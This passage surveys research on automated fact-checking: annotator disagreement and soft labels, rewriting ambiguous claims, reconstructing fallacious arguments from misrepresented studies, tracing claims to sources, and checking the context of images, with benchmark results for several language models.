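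Separating ambiguity from error requires someone to re-examine the cases. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this with a set of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. They inspected 344 examples where a language model had given a well-reasoned answer that contradicted the label. They judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, or 9.1% and 6.7% of the whole set. Ambiguity was probably more common in the original benchmarks, because a filter had removed about 42% of the examples as unverifiable or unclear. AmbiFC treats every annotation as a valid view, so its soft labels presumably contain both ambiguity and error.

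### Scoring a distribution

AmbiFC's strictest measure, the distribution score, is 1 minus the *total variation distance* between the predicted and human distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each verdict. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Seven annotators judged the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" against a passage saying that people in Britain may keep skunks without a licence. One answered "supported", one "neutral" and five "refuted". If a model answers "refuted" with 100% probability, its probabilities differ from the annotators' shares by 1/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The score is 1 minus half the sum of these differences, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71. A model that gives each verdict a third of the probability scores 13/21, or about 0.62. Putting all the probability on the majority verdict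 can therefore score higher than spreading it evenly, but an accurate estimate of the annotators' split scores higher than either.

Glockner and colleagues tested DeBERTaV3, a language model from 2021, in a pipeline that first selects evidence sentences and then predicts the verdict. The model scored 0.760 when trained on single labels and 0.826 when trained on the annotators' distributions. Always predicting the average distribution scored 0.597. Making the single-label model's probabilities less extreme was enough to raise its score to 0.795, which is more than half of the gain. The remaining 0.031 is the better estimate of how much a model gains by learning which claims people dispute.

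Adding the uncertain pairs to the training set also raised the score on uncertain test pairs from 0.642 to 0.751, while the score on certain pairs fell from 0.928 to 0.905. The addition roughly doubled the training data, which could explain some of the improvement. But the gains were largest for claims with features such as vagueness and underspecification, and smallest for claims with none of the listed features, as one would expect if the model had learned something about ambiguity.

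The model had learned less about why annotators disagreed. For pairs where annotators had given both "supported" and "refuted", the researchers showed the model only the sentences that one side had marked, then only the other side's. On average, this made the verdict of the side whose sentences were shown only 11.9 percentage points more likely. The model was also weak on refutation, which matters most for misinformation. Where at least one annotator had answered "refuted", its probability for that verdict was off by 0.19 on average. These results predate 2025, and current models may do much better.

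### Search queries are not rumours

AmbiFC's main limit is that its claims are search queries checked against Wikipedia. In its 2022 survey of datasets, the lab listed the earlier version among those without real-world misinformation. In a sample of 500 claims from that version, 27% were about laws and expected behaviour, 23% about films and 11% about sports. AmbiFC also has no overall verdict for a claim, only one distribution per passage.

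Turning a query into a claim may create ambiguity. The person who asked about skunks probably wanted to know the law where they lived, but the rewritten claim has no location. A fact-checker who has the original post can often recover such details. AmbiFC therefore shows how people read claims without context, as the standard pipeline receives them, but it may overstate how ambiguous the same claims were to the people who made them.

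Underspecified claims also occur outside search queries. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of clinical trials. The experts could read the original posts but still disagreed about what the writers meant. One writer stated that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping menstruation altogether. In the last round, agreement on the verdicts was only 0.124 on a scale where 0 is chance. But that round had just five claims, and none of the experts found a relevant trial for three of them, so much of the difficulty was missing evidence.

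AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also let annotators mark a disputed claim as too vague if they couldn't settle its meaning. The labels for unsettled claims have been very hard to predict. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, no system in the dataset's second shared task scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

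Language models sometimes give a one-sided verdict even when they have the conflicting evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected for 150 claims labelled as conflicting. The instructions described the conflicting label in detail and included three worked examples, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 29% of the claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for 30%, and two open models for 21% and 48%. With neutral instructions, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

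The models could often detect the conflict in the evidence. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence had material on both sides, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 claims where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Training may partly explain the one-sided verdicts. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that developers optimise language models to predict the majority label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reports that training them on the disagreement instead improves their classification and brings their predictions closer to the distribution of human labels, much as AmbiFC found for an older model.

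Xu's error rates call for some caution because Xu turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and nobody has independently validated the "conflicting" labels. One of the claims, for example, is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. "Refuted" is a defensible answer for most readers, and a soft label would give it partial credit, but Xu's measure counts it as an error.

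### Spelling out one reading

A more practical weakness of a distribution is that it doesn't show what the disagreement is about. If a system gives "refuted" a probability of 5/7 for the skunk claim, a reader can't know whether the answer depends on the country or two annotators made a mistake. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), who had both worked on AmbiFC, therefore propose in *DIS2DIS* that the system rewrite the claim so that the evidence clearly supports it. "The king of Cambodia does have power" becomes "The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence".

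They built a dataset of 1,501 rewrites, mostly from the AmbiFC claims with the most disagreement. One annotator labelled and revised each claim. A second annotator judged the revision and revised it again if the evidence did not yet fully support it. If three revisions weren't enough, the target became a statement that the evidence leaves the matter unclear. About half the claims needed only one revision.

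This work also gives reasons to doubt that disagreement always means ambiguity. Although the researchers had looked for disputed claims, annotators classed only 403 of the 1,501 items as ambiguous. They classed 562 as unsubstantiated, meaning that the evidence does not answer the question the claim raises. In a screening question about the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get, 21% of the rewrites named platinum or multi-platinum as the highest, although the passage later mentioned diamond. The people who wrote these had apparently stopped reading once they had enough to reject the claim.

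Staliūnaitė and Vlachos then trained Flan-T5, a small language model, to write the revisions. In a sample of 50 test items, human judges accepted 72% of its rewrites, compared with 82% of those written by people. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, given a few examples, reached 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference from Flan-T5. The study included no larger language model, so it offers little evidence of what current ones could do. Automatic scores were useless for ranking the systems, because copying the claim unchanged scored higher than any model's rewrites.

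Rewriting the claim seems better for readers because it states the condition on which the verdict depends. Soft labels remain useful for training and for detecting which claims need a rewrite. But a rewrite is chosen to fit the evidence, so it may not match what the speaker meant. If the post is misleading, rewriting could replace a false claim with a true one that the author never made. Showing both readings, with a verdict for each, would be safer. Sun, Warren and colleagues take a related approach in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, where the system explains in words which pieces of evidence conflict.

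Joseph and colleagues would rather have the system ask the person what they meant. This works for a patient asking about herbs, but less well for a rumour, because its author is rarely available or willing to clarify it. A fact-checking system would have to look for the intended reading in the original post.

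## What can a system do when no counter-evidence exists?

An original post often contains what makes its claim convincing, such as a photograph or a link to a scientific study. In *Towards Real-World Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, Gurevych writes that fighting misinformation means explaining why people believed a claim, why it is false, and why the alternative explanation is correct. The list comes from *The Debunking Handbook*, a 2020 guide to correcting misinformation. In the 2025 slides, she adds that automated fact-checking focuses on why a claim is false, and calls the rest "very important but less studied". Her Milner Prize Lecture at the Royal Society in November 2025 was about the same problem. *Iryna Gurevych receives Milner Award and delivers Milner Prize Lecture* (TU Darmstadt, 2025) describes the lecture's subject as content that leads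 people to a false conclusion even though its individual facts may be correct.

When no document contradicts a claim, a system can still use the material in the post. If it has the study behind the claim, it can show that the study does not support the claim. This local counter-evidence is available on the day the claim appears.

### From a real study to a false claim

The lab's main example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. People who made this claim could cite a real study from 2005, in which chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus by more than 90% at high concentrations. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) treats such a claim as the conclusion of a faulty argument. The argument starts from an *accurate premise*, something the study really found, which here is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. Other details of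 the study reveal gaps between this finding and the claim. For each gap, a language model has to write out the *fallacious premise*, the unstated false step needed to get from the study to the claim, and choose the type of fallacy from a list of nine.

| What the study did | Fallacious premise | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| It used cell cultures | The results apply to humans, because the human body consists of cells | Composition: what is true of a part is true of the whole |
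| It tested SARS-CoV-1, a different virus | Both viruses are coronaviruses, so the same treatment works | False equivalence |
| It tested chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect | False equivalence |

The accurate premise alone does not support the claim, but it would if all the fallacious premises were true. This reconstruction answers two of Gurevych's questions. The accurate premise explains why the claim seemed believable, and the fallacious premises show where the reasoning goes wrong. As with the shark rumour, though, the reconstruction shows only that the reason for believing the claim is bad. A drug that works on cells in a dish may also work in people, and only clinical trials could show that this one doesn't.

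The arguments in the dataset, Missci, come from Health Feedback, an organisation that works with scientists to check health claims. The researchers collected 527 of its articles and found 150 that linked to a misrepresented publication. Annotators reconstructed 184 arguments with 435 reasoning gaps. They agreed only moderately on the type of fallacy (alpha of 0.520), partly because several types can describe the same gap. On average, a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument, so even the combined list probably misses some.

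Missci assumes the source guarantee and does not test whether a system can obtain it. Glockner and colleagues say they cover claims that people present together with the publication as proof. The models receive short statements about the publication instead of its text. Annotators paraphrased these statements, such as "the study used cell cultures for their experiments", from the Health Feedback article, so a journalist has already found the study and picked out the details that matter.

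### Models that read the study

The follow-up dataset, MissciPlus, removes the second kind of help by replacing the paraphrases in 114 of the arguments with passages from the studies themselves (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*). The passage on chloroquine, for example, reports an experiment on "Vero E6 cells", and the model has to work out that the researchers did not treat any patients.

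Without the paraphrases, GPT-4 Turbo's best prompt led it to identify at least one of the annotated fallacies in 50.0% of the 84 test arguments, compared with 61.9% when it had them. These figures are rough because a smaller language model scored the answers with about 80% accuracy. Gurevych's descriptions of the results have become more cautious. The 2024 abstract refers to language models' "strong ability" to reconstruct fallacious arguments, while the 2025 slides describe their critical reasoning abilities as "limited", which fits these numbers better.

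Glockner and colleagues also used the 84 claims to test ordinary fact-checking. Without evidence, GPT-4, a model from 2023, labeled 85.3% of the claims false. Giving it the relevant passages from the misrepresented studies made it more likely to accept the claims, and it labeled 34.1% false and 27.4% true.

The drop from 85.3% to 34.1% overstates the effect. The first figure comes from a prompt that asked GPT-4 to write a fact-checking article, and most such articles reject the claim. When the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, GPT-4 called 68.3% false and 3.6% true. Some of those answers probably came from memory, since Health Feedback's articles were already on the web. When GPT-4 had the passages, it chose "not enough information" for 38.5% of the claims, which is reasonable if the only evidence is a study that doesn't settle the question. The increase in claims GPT-4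 called true, from 3.6% to 27.4%, is more worrying.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave the same 84 claims to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, using a short prompt adapted from the MissciPlus experiments and a detailed one with explicit fact-checking instructions. Hou had also worked on both earlier datasets.

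| Model and input | Called false | Called true | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, neutral question, no evidence | 68.3% | 3.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4, passages | 34.1% | 27.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5, no evidence | 84.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5, passages, short prompt | 42.5% | 18.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5, passages, detailed prompt | 69.0% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no evidence | 76.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
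| Claude Opus 4.7, passages, short prompt | 34.5% | 48.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, passages, detailed prompt | 48.0% | 26.6% | 21.8% |

GPT-5's large apparent improvement with the detailed prompt came only from abstaining less often, and the share of claims it accepted did not fall. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a smaller share with the detailed prompt, but still more than a quarter. Giving GPT-5 the whole study instead of selected passages lowered its acceptance rate slightly, to 15.9%.

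All 84 claims are false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the detailed prompt makes models better at judging claims or just more inclined to reject them. The second possibility is a real concern because, in a preliminary test by Glockner and colleagues, language models that had to say which fallacies applied found some in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true ones.

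Ghafoor and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with those of the Health Feedback reviewers. When GPT-5 had the whole study and the detailed prompt, part of its reasoning matched the reviewer's for 32.1% of the claims. Much of the rest was valid but different. Counting each fallacy separately, the researchers accepted 81.7% of GPT-5's explanations, either because they matched the reviewer's or because they were grounded in the study and sufficient to reject the claim. This figure may be too high, because the three models under test judged sufficiency, and the author who checked the grounding knew which model had written each explanation.

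### Can a system find the source itself?

All these experiments give the system the right study. Social media posts often mention research without linking to it, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) made finding the study a task in an annual fact-checking competition. Systems receive a post from X and must pick the paper it refers to from a fixed collection. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* cites UKP Lab's 2022 argument as a reason for the task.

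*SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (Rashid, Baniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came 11th of 37 teams in English. For each post, the system narrows 10,000 papers to 50, using shared words and similarity of meaning. A language model then rates from 0 to 10 how likely the post is to refer to each one. The right paper came first for 58% of the 6,076 test posts and was among the top five for 74%. This is encouraging for a system built on a fairly small language model from 2024.

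The task is still much easier than what Nguyen did for the shark rumour. Every test post refers to a paper in the collection, so the system never has to recognise that a claim has no scientific source, or that it comes from an advocacy group's statement.

AI agents that plan their own web searches are the obvious candidates for the harder version. There seems to be no published test of whether such an agent can trace a false claim to the source its author relied on. The nearest evidence is an audit of how AI search engines and research agents handle their own sources. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. An agent could cite badly and still be good at tracing false claims, so this is weak evidence about whether current agents can obtain the source guarantee.

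### Photographs with a false caption

The source is easier to identify when the claim is about an image. For example, Gurevych's slides show a photograph of people lying on the ground, with a caption describing them as coronavirus victims in China. Reuters had published the picture in March 2014 in a report on an art project in Frankfurt. A *reverse image search*, which looks for web pages containing a given picture, can find such a report. Because both pages show the same picture, the system can use the older one as evidence without first assuming that the caption is false. This avoids the circularity in the case of the Dutch protest, where nothing connected the claim to the report on gas extraction.

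Gurevych's lab uses the term *image contextualization* for working out where, when, why and by whom an image was originally made. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) presents a system that does this before judging the caption. The system runs a reverse image search, looks for Wikipedia entries that match the picture, and has a language model describe what is visible. Llama 3 then uses this evidence to determine the image's source, date, location and purpose, and the people, things and event it shows. If the date or location is missing, Llama 3 writes follow-up questions and looks for the answers in Wikipedia. Finally, a model compares the caption with this context and labels the caption accurate or out of context. Simple rules settle some cases earlier, for instance when the same caption accompanies the picture elsewhere on the web.

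The researchers compared COVE with three earlier systems on two datasets. NewsCLIPpings is a synthetic dataset of news photographs whose false captions come from other photographs. 5Pils-OOC, part of the 1,676-image 5Pils collection, contains 624 images that fact-checkers had investigated. Each has one true and one false caption, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| System | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | False captions detected, 5Pils-OOC |
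|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% |
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| COVE, with a trained classifier | 87.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |
| COVE, with Llama 3 as the judge | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3, given the correct context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% |

High scores on the synthetic dataset do not carry over to real misinformation. AITR, the best system on NewsCLIPpings, was hardly better than guessing on 5Pils-OOC. COVE did only slightly better. With the trained classifier, it beat SNIFFER by about five captions out of 1,248. With Llama 3 as the judge, it caught most of the false captions but also rejected two thirds of the true ones.

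Tonglet and colleagues had GPT-4 write the true captions in 5Pils-OOC from the contexts given in the fact-checks, because the original collection had no true captions. These captions repeat the correct context, so a model that receives that context will recognise almost all of them. The 92.1% for false captions is better evidence that context helps, since those captions come from real rumours. But the dataset can't show how often COVE would reject accurate captions written by people.

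COVE's main weakness is finding an image's context. Its score for dates, which is lower the more years a prediction is off, was 41.5 out of 100 on NewsCLIPpings and 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC. Many of the 5Pils-OOC images come from India and East Africa. Irrelevant Wikipedia entries caused a third of the errors in a manually checked sample.

When the context is good, people can reuse it to judge other captions. In a small study with images from NewsCLIPpings, three students judged 90 new captions for 30 images. Their accuracy, by majority vote, rose from 34.4% to 85.6% once they saw COVE's context. Three others, who saw SNIFFER's explanations, improved from 38.9% to 60.0%. Since 68 of the captions were false, answering "out of context" every time would have scored 75.6%, so COVE's context helped, but less than the rise suggests. The study used only images whose first false caption the system had already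 caught.

### Later work on images

*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) introduced a much larger dataset, with 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages from 22 fact-checking organisations. On it, general-purpose models that can read images mostly matched or beat COVE at finding the context. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored 30.3 for dates and 45.0 for locations, compared with COVE's 17.3 and 33.0.

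The researchers also measured how much the context improves verdicts on the English claims. GPT-4o-mini was right 60.9% of the time with only the image and the claim. Adding the context that the system worked out itself raised this to 62.6%, and adding the correct context, taken from the fact-checks, raised it to 84.9%. Adding the raw results of the reverse image search gave 68.8%, so summarising them as context lost useful information. The reported precision and recall imply that about 70% of the test claims have the same label, so always giving that label would have worked at least as well as any of these methods except the one with the correct context.

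DEFAME, a system from another group that can choose between several search tools, reached 81.2% without a separate contextualization step. This weakens the case for reconstructing a picture's context to reach a verdict. The context is still worth reconstructing because readers need the true story of the picture, the third item on Gurevych's list.

Reverse image search often finds nothing, as happened for 172 of the 624 images in 5Pils-OOC. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, January 2026), a joint project with KU Leuven in Belgium, looks for news articles about the event that the picture seems to show. For 5Pils-OOC, it searches 77,538 New York Times articles and uses the dates and places of the best matches. On the 172 images, Qwen2.5-VL with these articles beat COVE by more than 8 points on a 100-point score for date and location combined. COVE remained better over all 624 images,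 most of which have search results.

Exact answers are still rare. On a test set of New York Times photographs, Qwen2.5-VL with the retrieved articles named the right location for 35.5% of the images and the exact date for 4.8%, compared with 32.5% and 3.2% without them. An article about a similar-looking event is weaker evidence than a page with the same picture, because the event may be unrelated to the photograph. When Tonglet and colleagues examined 50 of the photographs, they found that adding the articles had corrected the model's location in five cases and replaced a correct location with a wrong one in six.
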